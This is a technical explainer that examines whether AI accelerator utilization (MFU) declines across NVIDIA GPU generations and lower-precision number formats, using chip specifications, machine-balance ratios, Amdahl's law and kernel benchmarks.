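# Whether AI chip utilization falls as matrix throughput outgrows memory and software

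## What utilization means and why it might fall

Training a large language model consists mainly of multiplying large matrices of numbers. Companies train these models on accelerator chips, mostly NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs), which have circuits built for that operation. Makers advertise an accelerator's peak rate, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) those circuits could do per second if they were never idle. Real training runs fall well short of this peak. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the fraction of the peak that a run reaches. It equals the number of FLOPs the model needs per second of training, divided by the chip's peak rate.

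Between NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 and its GB200, peak throughput rose eightfold for 16-bit numbers, and 32-fold for developers who also switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Training may not have sped up as much. This matters when estimating a lab's computing power from its stock of chips, because such estimates multiply peak throughput by an assumed utilization. *Estimation*, the methods page for the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%. There is a simple argument that utilization falls with each generation of chips. If it does, estimates that assume a constant figure will be too high.

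### From tokens per second to a percentage

Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. Other researchers soon adopted it. In *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues preferred it to counts of the operations the hardware executes, because those counts depend on the system and the implementation.

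Calculating utilization requires the number of tokens (word fragments) each GPU processes per second, the FLOPs each token takes, and the GPU's peak FLOPs per second. Training a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, takes about 6N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of parameters. The forward pass takes two FLOPs per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes four. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token, N counts only the parameters active for each token.

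NVIDIA's *Performance* page lists training benchmarks for the company's own software. In one, 256 GB200 GPUs trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, using an 8-bit number format. Each GPU processed 783 tokens per second.

- FLOPs per token: 6 × 405 billion = 2.43 trillion
- Delivered throughput: 2.43 trillion × 783 per second ≈ 1,903 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOPs per second)
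- MFU: 1,903 ÷ 5,000, the GB200's 8-bit peak ≈ 38%

Delivered throughput, the middle line, is what determines how long training takes. It does not depend on the peak at all.

NVIDIA's figure for this run is 1,976 TFLOP/s, about 4% higher. The gap probably comes from attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the text, because the rule of six leaves it out. Attention takes up a larger share of the arithmetic when the text is longer or the model is smaller. It makes up 22% under the formula that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) uses for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reading 8,192 tokens at a time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits attention, which lowers its figure by about 2%. Two MFU figures can therefore differ because of convention alone, even when neither contains a mistake in counting FLOPs.

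MFU also excludes repeated work. To save memory, many runs discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, so the hardware does about 8 FLOPs per parameter while MFU still includes only 6. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that GPU utilization can stay high while MFU drops, because a GPU waiting for memory still registers as busy.

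Reported utilization varies widely. Hagemann and colleagues reached 70.5% with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on A100s in 2023, and the Beam developers reached 21% on B300s in 2026. The two runs differ in model, scale and software as well as in chip, so they don't establish a trend.

### The parts of a GPU

An NVIDIA GPU is an array of streaming multiprocessors, and the H100 has 132. Each contains four tensor cores, which multiply small matrices, and 128 general-purpose arithmetic units (CUDA cores) for everything else, such as normalization and activation functions. A few special function units compute exponentials, which attention needs in large numbers. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from NVIDIA, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report that the tensor cores in one H100 multiprocessor do 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, while the CUDA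 cores do 256 on 32-bit numbers. They add that the gap has widened with every generation.

Model weights and intermediate results sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The H100 has 80 GB of it and can read 3.35 TB per second. Each multiprocessor also has a small, much faster store on the chip itself, 256 KB in the H100, which serves as shared memory and cache. A kernel, the program that runs one operation on the GPU, copies tiles of the matrices from HBM into shared memory, multiplies them there and writes the result back. A large matrix multiplication uses each number many times once it has arrived. Normalization uses it once or twice, so it runs at the speed of the HBM however fast the tensor cores are. (The ratio of peak arithmetic to memory bandwidth, which marks the border between the two cases, is the machine balance.)

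Large models need many GPUs, which exchange data over links. NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link, carries 900 GB/s per GPU in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and twice that in the next generation, Blackwell. Slower networks connect GPUs that are farther apart. Software overlaps this communication with computation where it can. The remaining communication time, when a GPU waits for others and computes nothing, is called exposed communication.

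The H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s is the product of 132 multiprocessors, 4,096 FLOPs per multiprocessor per cycle, and 1.83 billion cycles per second. This assumes the tensor cores' maximum clock, which the chip does not hold under heavy load. During one sustained 16-bit multiplication, Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1.35 billion cycles per second, because power and temperature limits slowed the chip. At that clock, even a perfect program would reach only about 74% of the peak.

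### Number formats and peak rates

Tensor cores run faster on shorter numbers. BF16, a 16-bit format, has long been the usual choice for training. NVIDIA (2022) introduced FP8 with the H100. FP8 takes half the storage of BF16 and runs at twice the rate. It comes in two variants, one with finer steps and one with a wider range.

Eight or four bits cannot cover the range of values in a neural network unless software rescales the numbers first. One scale factor for a whole matrix works badly if a few entries are very large, because the small ones then round to zero. Newer formats therefore give each small block its own scale. In MXFP8, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, values range only from −6 to 6, so 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale and the whole matrix also has a 32-bit scale. Finding the scales, rounding the values and packing them is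 extra work, most of which does not run on the tensor cores.

| GPU | BF16 | FP8 or MXFP8 | FP4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 | 312 | none | none |
| H100 (SXM version) | 989 | 1,979 | none |
| GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| GB300, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

*Dense peak rates in TFLOP/s, from NVIDIA's specifications.*

Many published peaks are higher than these because they assume structured sparsity, a feature that skips part of the work when half the weights are zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary language-model training does not use it. NVIDIA lists both rates for the A100, 312 and 624. For the H100 it lists only the sparse rates, 1,979 for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, and explains in a footnote to the datasheet that the rates without sparsity are half as high. The sparse BF16 rate is therefore the same as the dense FP8 rate, which makes the two easy to confuse. Dividing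 the throughput of an ordinary BF16 run by 1,979 gives half its real utilization.

NVIDIA quotes 360,000 TFLOP/s of BF16 with sparsity for a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs. That is 5,000 per GPU, or 2,500 without sparsity. The dense figure is not always half the sparse one. For FP4 on a GB300 rack, NVIDIA lists 1,440,000 TFLOP/s sparse and 1,080,000 dense, or 20,000 and 15,000 per GPU. Peak throughput also differs between variants of a chip. The Beam developers divided by 2,250 TFLOP/s to calculate utilization on their version of the B300.

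Utilization also depends on which precision's peak is used as the denominator. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, always divides by the BF16 peak. Hu does the same even for 4-bit training, and notes that the result can exceed 100%. One of Hu's runs, with NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software on GB200s, delivered about 1,600 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 64% of the BF16 peak and 16% of the FP4 peak. Neither peak fits well, because attention and the output layer, about 28% of the arithmetic, stayed in BF16.

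Pedersen and colleagues use a mixed-precision peak for such cases: the total arithmetic, divided by the least time the chip would need if it did each part at that part's own peak. If *Fᵢ* is the arithmetic done in format *i* and *Pᵢ* the peak for that format, then

mixed-precision peak = Σ*Fᵢ* ÷ Σ(*Fᵢ* / *Pᵢ*).

For Hu's run, this gives roughly 5,500 TFLOP/s and an MFU of 29%. The same run therefore has three utilization figures, and comparing runs means little unless both use the same kind of peak.

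### The argument for falling utilization

The case for a decline rests on three premises and an inference from them.

1. Peak matrix speed grows fastest. Chip designers have spent most of their additional transistors on tensor cores, and each shorter number format multiplies the rate again.
2. Other resources grow more slowly. These include HBM bandwidth, the general-purpose and special function units, and the links between GPUs.
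3. Software lags further behind. New tensor cores need new kernels, and new formats need new training recipes.
4. Therefore the part of each training step that the tensor cores do not speed up takes a growing share of the time, and utilization falls.

If memory and links keep falling behind matrix throughput, the decline in utilization should last. If software is the cause, utilization should dip when a chip arrives and recover as programmers catch up. There is some sign that software does catch up. Between NVIDIA's software releases 26.04 and 26.06, training of the MoE model DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s sped up by 28%, from NVIDIA's earlier figure of 4,965 tokens per second per GPU to 6,338. But other software gaps remained in 2026. Pedersen and colleagues had to test NVFP4 multiplication with an internal NVIDIA program because PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, did not yet fully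 support it.

How far utilization falls depends on how much of the step the faster units cover. The calculation is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Take a training step that lasts one unit of time, and let a share *f* of it speed up by a factor *k* while the rest stays as it was. The new step lasts (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*, so

speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

The model does the same arithmetic as before, so delivered throughput rises by a factor of this speedup, while the peak rises by a factor of *k*. Utilization is throughput divided by peak, so it changes by a factor of the speedup divided by *k*.

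Suppose matrix multiplication takes 70% of the step and becomes twice as fast. The new step lasts 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, the speedup is 1.54, and utilization drops to 77% of its former level. A run that had 40% now has 31%. Further doublings help less each time:

| Matrix speed (*k*) | Speedup of the step | Utilization relative to the start | Share of the step not accelerated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 30% |
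| 2 | 1.54 | 77% | 46% |
| 4 | 2.11 | 53% | 63% |
| 8 | 2.58 | 32% | 77% |

The speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), here 3.33, however large *k* becomes. Given a measured speedup *S*, the formula can be rearranged to find the share that sped up, *f* = (1 − 1/*S*) / (1 − 1/*k*). A run that gains 30% from doubled matrix speed therefore had an *f* of about 0.46. If the gain comes from a shorter number format, *f* is the share of the step that runs at low precision.

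This simplification can overstate or understate the fall in utilization. A new chip usually speeds up the rest of the step as well. If the rest speeds up by a factor of *m*, utilization changes by a factor of 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *k*/*m*), so it does not fall when *m* keeps pace with *k*. Shorter numbers also speed up some of the memory traffic, but they require scaling and packing, which add time that the old step did not include.

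A GPU can also do some of this work while its tensor cores are busy. Hu models the time for one stage of 4-bit training as the time for work that cannot overlap, plus the time for either the matrix multiplication or the preparation of its inputs, whichever is longer. Under this model, time saved by faster tensor cores shortens the stage by the same amount until preparation takes longer than multiplication, after which further speedups have no effect.

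### Three different claims

People who say that utilization is falling may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One claim is that utilization falls at fixed precision, so that a model trained in BF16 gets a smaller share of the BF16 peak on a GB200 than on an H100. This requires the rest of the system to speed up less than the tensor cores, and a modest lag lowers utilization only modestly. The BF16 peak grew 2.5-fold between those two chips. If everything else had only doubled in speed, a step with *f* = 0.7 would keep 93% of its former utilization.

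Another claim is that utilization falls when precision drops. Moving from BF16 to FP4 on one GB200 raises the applicable peak fourfold but doesn't change the memory, the links or the other arithmetic units. Utilization therefore almost certainly falls, and with *f* = 0.7 it roughly halves. Training can still be much faster. Hu's BF16 run had an MFU of 44%, compared with 29% for the NVFP4 run measured against its mixed-precision peak, yet the NVFP4 run processed 47% more tokens per second.

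Amdahl's law does not support the much stronger claim that delivered throughput stops growing. As long as part of the step speeds up and nothing else slows down, the whole step gets faster, though by less each time. Throughput would stay flat only if new overhead took up all the time saved, which in the example with *f* = 0.7 and *k* = 2 is 35% of the old step. Hu warns that the work surrounding 4-bit multiplications can erase the gain when separate kernels keep moving intermediate results through HBM, but this is a problem with particular software that better kernels can fix.

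## Evidence from chip specifications

Data sheets are enough to test the premise that matrix throughput outgrows memory and links. The table below covers six NVIDIA GPUs, from the V100 (2017), the first with tensor cores, to Rubin (2026), the successor to Blackwell.

| GPU | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Peak at lowest training precision (TFLOP/s) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
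| V100 (2017) | 125 | 125 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| A100, 80 GB (2020) | 312 | 312 | 2.04 | 0.6 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 3.35 | 0.9 |
| GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 10,000 (FP4) | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2,500 | 15,000 (FP4) | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 35,000 (FP4) | 19.2 | 3.0 |

*Dense peaks per GPU, from NVIDIA's specifications. The V100's 16-bit format is FP16, which has a narrower range than BF16. NVLink figures add both directions together.*

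The Rubin row comes from NVIDIA's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's headline figure of 50,000 TFLOP/s per GPU assumes sparsity, and the dense rate for training is 35,000 TFLOP/s.

Rubin's memory and links are slower than NVIDIA first planned. In July 2026, an NVIDIA article on the chip's architecture still listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth. In October, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that the company had lowered both. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, puts the cuts at 12.7% and 16.7% respectively, with no change to the arithmetic rates. Memory bandwidth fell further in the eight-GPU version of Rubin, from 176 to 130 TB/s in total, or about 16 TB/s per GPU.

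### Machine balance

Machine balance is the number of FLOPs a kernel must do for each byte it moves to or from HBM to keep the tensor cores busy. For an H100 in BF16, it is 989 trillion FLOP per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 295 FLOP per byte. A similar ratio for NVLink divides peak throughput by the rate at which GPUs exchange data.

| GPU | FLOP per HBM byte, 16-bit | FLOP per HBM byte, lowest precision | FLOP per NVLink byte, 16-bit | FLOP per NVLink byte, lowest precision |
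|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| V100 | 139 | 139 | 417 | 417 |
| A100, 80 GB | 153 | 153 | 520 | 520 |
| H100 | 295 | 591 | 1,099 | 2,199 |
| GB200 | 312 | 1,250 | 1,389 | 5,556 |
| GB300 | 312 | 1,875 | 1,389 | 8,333 |
| Rubin | 208 | 1,823 | 1,333 | 11,667 |

For 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio of peak throughput to memory bandwidth nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100, because peak throughput tripled while bandwidth rose by 64%. The ratio barely changed from the H100 to the GB200, which has 2.5 times the H100's peak throughput and 2.4 times its bandwidth.

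Even the one jump depends on which versions of the chips are compared. The A100 first came with 40 GB of slower memory, which gave it a balance of about 201. The H200, a later version of the Hopper chip with faster memory (4.8 TB/s), has a balance of 206, which is almost no increase over the first A100.

After Hopper, most of the rise in the ratio of peak matrix throughput to memory bandwidth comes from lower-precision number formats. This ratio is 4.2 times as high for a GB200 running FP4 as for an H100 running BF16. Switching from BF16 to FP4 accounts for a factor of 4, and the new hardware accounts for a factor of 1.06.

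With Rubin, the ratio of peak throughput to memory bandwidth (the balance) falls in BF16 but keeps rising in FP8. Rubin has 2.4 times the GB200's memory bandwidth but only 1.6 times its BF16 peak, so the BF16 balance falls by a third. The FP8 peak grew 3.5-fold, from 5,000 to 17,500 TFLOP/s, which raises the FP8 balance from 625 to 911 FLOP per byte. In FP4, Rubin's balance is 46% above the GB200's but 3% below the GB300's. With the 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth that NVIDIA originally announced, Rubin's balances would have been 182 in BF16, 795 in FP8 and 1,591 in FP4.

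Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how these ratios could affect utilization. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 70% of a training step on the older chip, and HBM bandwidth limits the other 30%. Moving from an A100 to an H100 would then reduce BF16 utilization to 78% of its former level, while moving from an H100 to a GB200 would reduce it only to 98%. Moving from a GB200 to Rubin would bring utilization to 111% of its former level in BF16 and 88% in FP8. The specifications therefore suggest that, at fixed precision, utilization falls with some upgrades and rises with others.

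### How large a matrix must be

When a shorter number format doubles the balance, memory does not become twice as serious a constraint, because shorter numbers also take fewer bytes to move.

Take the multiplication of two square matrices with *N* rows and columns. It needs 2*N*³ FLOPs. If each input number takes *b* bytes and each output takes 2 bytes, as in BF16, the kernel reads 2*bN*² bytes and writes 2*N*². This assumes that each number crosses between HBM and the chip only once. The FLOPs per byte are

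2*N*³ ÷ (2*bN*² + 2*N*²) = *N* / (*b* + 1).

The tensor cores can reach their peak only if this is at least the machine balance, so the smallest sufficient *N* is the balance times (*b* + 1). On a GB200:

- BF16: 312.5 × (2 + 1) ≈ 940
- FP8: 625 × (1 + 1) = 1,250
- FP4: 1,250 × (0.5 + 1) = 1,875

Going from BF16 to FP4 quadruples the balance but only doubles the threshold matrix size. The threshold grows only because the outputs stay at 16 bits. If they shrank along with the inputs, it would remain at 940 in every format.

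| GPU | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100, 80 GB | 460 | none | none |
| H100 | 890 | 1,180 | none |
| GB200 | 940 | 1,250 | 1,875 |
| GB300 | 940 | 1,250 | 2,800 |
| Rubin | 625 | 1,820 | 2,730 |

*Approximate smallest square matrix that can saturate the tensor cores, with BF16 outputs.*

The GB300 has a higher FP4 threshold than the GB200 because its peak FP4 throughput is 50% higher, while its memory bandwidth is the same.

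Large dense models easily exceed these thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and a training batch supplies thousands of tokens at a time. MoE models have less margin, because each expert (one of the model's sub-networks) has smaller matrices and receives only some of the tokens. A weight matrix in a DeepSeek-V3 expert measures 7,168 by 2,048. By the same accounting, a GB200 needs about 390 tokens per expert to saturate its tensor cores in BF16, and about 460 in FP4. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so 460 tokens per expert corresponds to a batch of roughly 15,000 tokens across the GPUs that share the experts. A training run can supply that many, but if it spreads them unevenly, some experts will fall below the threshold.

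Several other quantities do not shrink with the inputs:

- **Outputs.** Training software often keeps the gradients of the weights in 32 bits. With 4-byte outputs, the GB200's FP4 threshold rises from 1,875 to 3,125.
- **Scale factors.** NVFP4's block scales bring the real size to 4.5 bits per number and raise the threshold by about 4%.
- **Optimizer state.** The optimizer is the part of the software that updates the weights. Adam, a common choice, usually keeps two running averages and a copy of each weight in 32 bits.

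On a single GPU, the optimizer update can take a large share of training time. One Adam update moves about 30 bytes per parameter, or 240 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. That takes 30 milliseconds at the GB200's 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, whatever format the multiplications use. At peak speed, the multiplications for 16,384 tokens take 315 milliseconds in BF16 and 79 in FP4. Switching from BF16 to FP4 would raise the update's share of the combined time from 9% to 28%. Large runs split the update across many GPUs, which makes it a much smaller part of the step.

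### Links between GPUs

NVLink bandwidth has grown more slowly than memory bandwidth. A Rubin GPU has ten times the NVLink bandwidth of a V100 and 21 times the memory bandwidth. Since the GB200, the ratio of matrix throughput to NVLink bandwidth has changed little in 16-bit arithmetic but has more than doubled in FP4, from 5,556 to 11,667 FLOP per byte.

As with HBM traffic, only some of the data that GPUs exchange shrinks with the number format. For example, software can send FP8 activations between experts while still summing gradients in 16 or 32 bits. The ratio of matrix throughput to link bandwidth at the lowest precision is therefore an upper limit on how far links have fallen behind.

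Bandwidth per GPU also doesn't show how many GPUs NVLink connects. An H100 server usually connects 8 and a GB200 rack connects 72, so traffic that would have crossed a slower network between H100 servers can stay on NVLink inside the rack. A Rubin GPU's network bandwidth beyond the rack is 0.45 TB/s, only 15% of its NVLink bandwidth. A model whose heaviest communication fits inside one rack could therefore gain more from the new generation than the NVLink column suggests, but only measured training runs can establish how much.

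### Ratios inside the chip

Tensor cores depend on resources inside the processor as well as on memory outside it. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach et al., 2026) compares these resources in each streaming multiprocessor on Hopper and Blackwell. BF16 matrix throughput doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 FLOPs per clock cycle, but shared memory still supplies 128 bytes per cycle and the special function units still compute 16 exponentials per cycle. The B200 and GB200 have 148 multiprocessors to the H100's 132, which raises total shared memory bandwidth and exponential throughput by only 12% at the same clock speed.

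Shared memory is unchanged, so reading the inputs to a multiplication on Blackwell can take as long as the arithmetic. Producing a tile of 128 by 128 numbers, with an inner dimension of *d*, takes 2 × 128 × 128 × *d* FLOPs, or 4*d* cycles on Blackwell. The tensor cores must also read 128*d* numbers from each of two inputs, a total of 512*d* bytes in BF16, which also takes 4*d* cycles. At Hopper's rate, the arithmetic would take 8*d* cycles, twice as long as the reading.

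NVIDIA compensated for this in Blackwell's design. Each multiprocessor has 256 KB of tensor memory, which stores the results of matrix operations so that they no longer take up registers. Two multiprocessors can also work on one multiplication together, with each loading half of one input. In the example, pairing reduces the reading time from 4*d* cycles to 3*d*, and larger tiles reduce it further. Programmers have to write kernels that use these features, so how much the ratio limits utilization depends partly on software.

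Shorter formats don't make this ratio worse on a GB200, because FP4 divides both the arithmetic time and the reading time by four. However, Hu (2026) points out in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* that FP4 speeds up the matrix products in attention but not the softmax between them, which needs exponentials.

Later chips have restored some of the balance between exponential and matrix throughput. Zadouri and colleagues note that the B300 and GB300 compute 32 exponentials per cycle, double the earlier rate. According to NVIDIA, Rubin keeps that rate for 32-bit exponentials and reaches four times Blackwell's rate for 16-bit ones.

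| Per multiprocessor and clock cycle | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BF16 matrix FLOPs | 4,096 | 8,192 | 8,192 | about 8,192 |
| FP8 matrix FLOPs | 8,192 | 16,384 | 16,384 | about 32,768 |
| 32-bit exponentials | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| BF16 FLOPs per exponential | 256 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| FP8 FLOPs per exponential | 512 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 |

The matrix rates for Rubin are inferred from its peaks. NVIDIA's article describes a doubling of tensor core throughput per clock without limiting it to particular formats. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports the doubling for FP8 and FP4, and the specifications fit that account. Rubin has 224 multiprocessors, about 1.5 times as many as a B200, and its BF16 peak is 1.6 times as high. More multiprocessors and a slightly faster clock explain that increase, but the 3.5-fold rise in FP8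 also requires a doubling of throughput per clock.

The shortage of exponential throughput that appeared with the GB200 had disappeared by the GB300, at least relative to Hopper. On Rubin it returns for kernels that combine FP8 multiplication with 32-bit exponentials, but not for those that can use 16-bit exponentials. Ibarra and colleagues also report that kernels can use up to 328 KiB of shared memory on Rubin, compared with 228 KiB on Blackwell. The added capacity allows larger tiles, which need fewer reads for the same arithmetic.

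### Long-run trends

Computer architects have long called the lag of memory behind processors the "memory wall". *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami et al., 2024) measured this lag over about 20 years of server hardware. Peak arithmetic rates grew 3.0-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates compound to roughly 60,000-fold for arithmetic and 100-fold for memory bandwidth.

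The series begins with general-purpose processors, so it includes the moves to GPUs, tensor cores and number formats with fewer bits. NVIDIA's specifications make it possible to separate the change in number formats from the other two.

| Growth per two years | V100 to H100 (2017–2022) | H100 to Rubin (2022–2026) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit matrix peak | 2.3× | 2.0× |
| Peak at lowest training precision | 3.0× | 4.2× |
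| HBM bandwidth | 1.7× | 2.4× |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.6× | 1.8× |

Up to the H100, the specifications closely match the long-run trend if peak throughput is measured in each chip's shortest number format. Since then, memory bandwidth has grown faster than peak 16-bit throughput, so the gap between arithmetic and memory has kept widening only for developers who adopt FP8 or FP4. With so few chips, these growth rates depend heavily on which endpoints are chosen. A comparison ending at the GB300 would show 16-bit throughput and memory bandwidth growing at nearly the same pace.

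The memory wall argument also applies less to training than to serving models. Gholami and colleagues found that memory bandwidth can be the main bottleneck for decoder models, which generate text one token at a time. Generating a token for a single user requires reading every active weight and doing only about two FLOPs with each. Training uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once, so the arithmetic intensity of its large multiplications can exceed even a balance of 1,800.

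### From peak rates to training time

A specification gives the speed of each unit, but the effect on a training step depends on how long the step waits for that unit. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (Hu, 2026) tested this on GB200s by replacing some of the special function units' work with short polynomials evaluated on the CUDA cores. In three cases, complete training steps sped up by 2.7%, 2.9% and 8.0%, with the largest gain in the experts of an MoE model. In another test, the core of an exponential calculation ran 1.9 times as fast by itself, but the full training step sped up by less than 0.1% because the calculation was a small part of the kernel and much of it already overlapped with other work.

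Chips also may not sustain the clock speeds used to calculate their peak rates, as Pedersen and colleagues found with the H100. Peak rates also don't measure how much of the software is ready. Ibarra and colleagues note that Hopper's kernels do not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, but engineers will still have to tune them to reach Rubin's full speed. Two chips with the same machine balance could therefore start out with very different utilization.

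The change in utilization implied by NVIDIA's projections depends on which number formats are compared. The company projected that the GB200 would train a large MoE model four times as fast as the same number of H100s. The GB200's peak FP8 throughput is only 2.5 times the H100's, so if both clusters used FP8, utilization would have to rise by almost 60%. NVIDIA also projects that an MoE model with 10 trillion parameters will need a quarter as many GPUs on Rubin as on the GB200. If both chips use the same low-precision format, peak throughput rises 3.5-fold and utilization must rise by 14%. If the GB200 uses FP8 and Rubin uses FP4, peak throughput rises sevenfold and the projection implies that utilization falls by 43%.

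## Evidence from single kernels: matrix multiplication and attention

A kernel benchmark runs one operation repeatedly on one GPU, without optimizer updates or traffic from other GPUs. The result is therefore close to the best utilization a training run could reach in that operation. Large matrix multiplications should lose the least utilization to slow memory and slow exponentials. Judging by the specifications, attention, which combines matrix products with exponentials, should lose the most.

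### Large matrix multiplications

Pedersen and colleagues timed square matrix multiplications on a GB200 in several formats. Their baseline was TF32, a format that rounds 32-bit numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them and has half BF16's peak rate. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, the speedups over TF32 were:

| Format | Ideal speedup | Measured speedup | Share of ideal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
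| BF16 | 2 | 1.78 | 89% |
| FP8 | 4 | 3.27 | 82% |
| NVFP4 | 8 | 6.10 | 76% |

Utilization therefore falls slightly at each step down in precision. NVFP4 ran 3.4 times as fast as BF16, compared with an ideal of 4. By Amdahl's law, the work that took about 94% of the BF16 kernel's time sped up fourfold.

These ratios do not measure utilization directly, because TF32 also falls short of its peak. For TF32, NVIDIA's library used older kernels that waste more arithmetic, which makes the other formats look slightly better by comparison.

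HBM bandwidth is unlikely to explain the shortfall. A GB200 needs matrices of about 1,875 rows and columns to saturate its tensor cores in FP4, and all of these were more than twice that size. Padding does not explain it either. Kernels divide a matrix into tiles of fixed size and fill the last tiles with zeros, so the tensor cores do some useless work. For matrices of at least 4,096 whose dimensions are multiples of 128, this added 2–3% to the arithmetic on average and 9% at most. The overhead was almost the same in 16-bit, FP8 and NVFP4 arithmetic. (It can exceed 50% for matrices smaller than 512, but large models rarely use those in training.)

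Matrix size still affects utilization, because launching the kernel and loading the first tiles take up a larger share of a shorter run. At peak speed, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 55 microseconds in BF16 and 14 in FP4, and both formats need some startup time on top of that. Pedersen and colleagues tested NVFP4 on matrices with dimensions up to 32,768 and found that the speedups approached their ideal values as the matrices grew.

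The scale factors of the short formats are another cost, which Pedersen and colleagues consider part of the reason for the shortfall. A kernel loads these in blocks of 512 bytes. In FP8, one block covers a 128-by-128 piece of an input matrix, and in NVFP4 it covers only 128 by 64. NVFP4 kernels also typically work on pieces that are twice as long, so the number of blocks per tile rises fourfold:

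| | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typical tile (rows × columns × inner dimension) | 128 × 256 × 128 | 128 × 256 × 256 |
| Input numbers per tile | 49,152 bytes | 49,152 bytes |
| Scale-factor blocks per tile | 3 | 12 |
| Scale factors per tile | 1,536 bytes | 6,144 bytes |
| Scale factors relative to input numbers | 3% | 12.5% |
| Tensor core time at peak rate | 512 cycles | 512 cycles |

During 512 cycles of arithmetic, an NVFP4 kernel must load four times as many scale factors as an FP8 kernel. At 128 bytes per cycle, shared memory needs 396 cycles to supply a tile and its scales in FP8, and 432 in NVFP4. Both fit within the 512 cycles, so the extra scales need not slow the kernel, but they leave less room for delays.

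These tests timed only the multiplication. They excluded finding the scales and rounding the inputs, which training repeats for new activations and gradients at every step.

Some published results for Blackwell are much closer to the peak, but they are not reliable. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, report that a B200 reached 1,926 TFLOP/s in BF16, which they give as 96% of its peak. This implies a peak of 2,000 TFLOP/s, but the usual figure is 2,250, which would make the result 86%. They also report 1,514 TFLOP/s in BF16 for the H200. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so this is 53% above its dense peak of 989. Another of their tables lists the B200's BF16 throughput as 482 TFLOP/s, a quarter of the first figure. Errors or undeclared differences in method of this size make the 96% poor evidence that Blackwell's tensor cores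 come close to their peak.

### Power and clock speed

A GPU's power limit can reduce utilization more than scale factors do, because the GPU lowers its clock when busy tensor cores bring it to that limit.

Sustained BF16 multiplication of 16,384 × 16,384 matrices limited an H100 to about 74% of its peak. The clock varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz, or 66% and 85% of the tensor cores' maximum clock speed. At the average of 1,352 MHz, an H100 would deliver about 731 TFLOP/s if its tensor cores never idled.

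A power limit can also lower utilization, an effect that machine balance does not include. When power is the constraint, throughput equals the power limit divided by the energy used per FLOP. A new chip with twice as many tensor cores but the same power limit and energy per FLOP would therefore deliver the same throughput as the old chip, at half the utilization. In practice its throughput would rise somewhat, because tensor cores use less energy per FLOP at lower clocks and voltages. Chipmakers also raise power limits and improve efficiency with each generation, but utilization still falls if these improvements do not keep up with peak throughput.

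For the GB200, Pedersen and colleagues give a figure of about 55% during 50 minutes of sustained 16-bit multiplication. This is the clock speed as a share of its maximum, multiplied by the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores were active. It is not directly comparable to the H100's 74%, which is the clock share alone. The GB200's maximum clock is 2,062 MHz, so a chip would score 55% with its tensor cores active in every cycle at 1,134 MHz, or in 75% of cycles at 1,512 MHz. The figure therefore does not show how much of the loss came from the clock.

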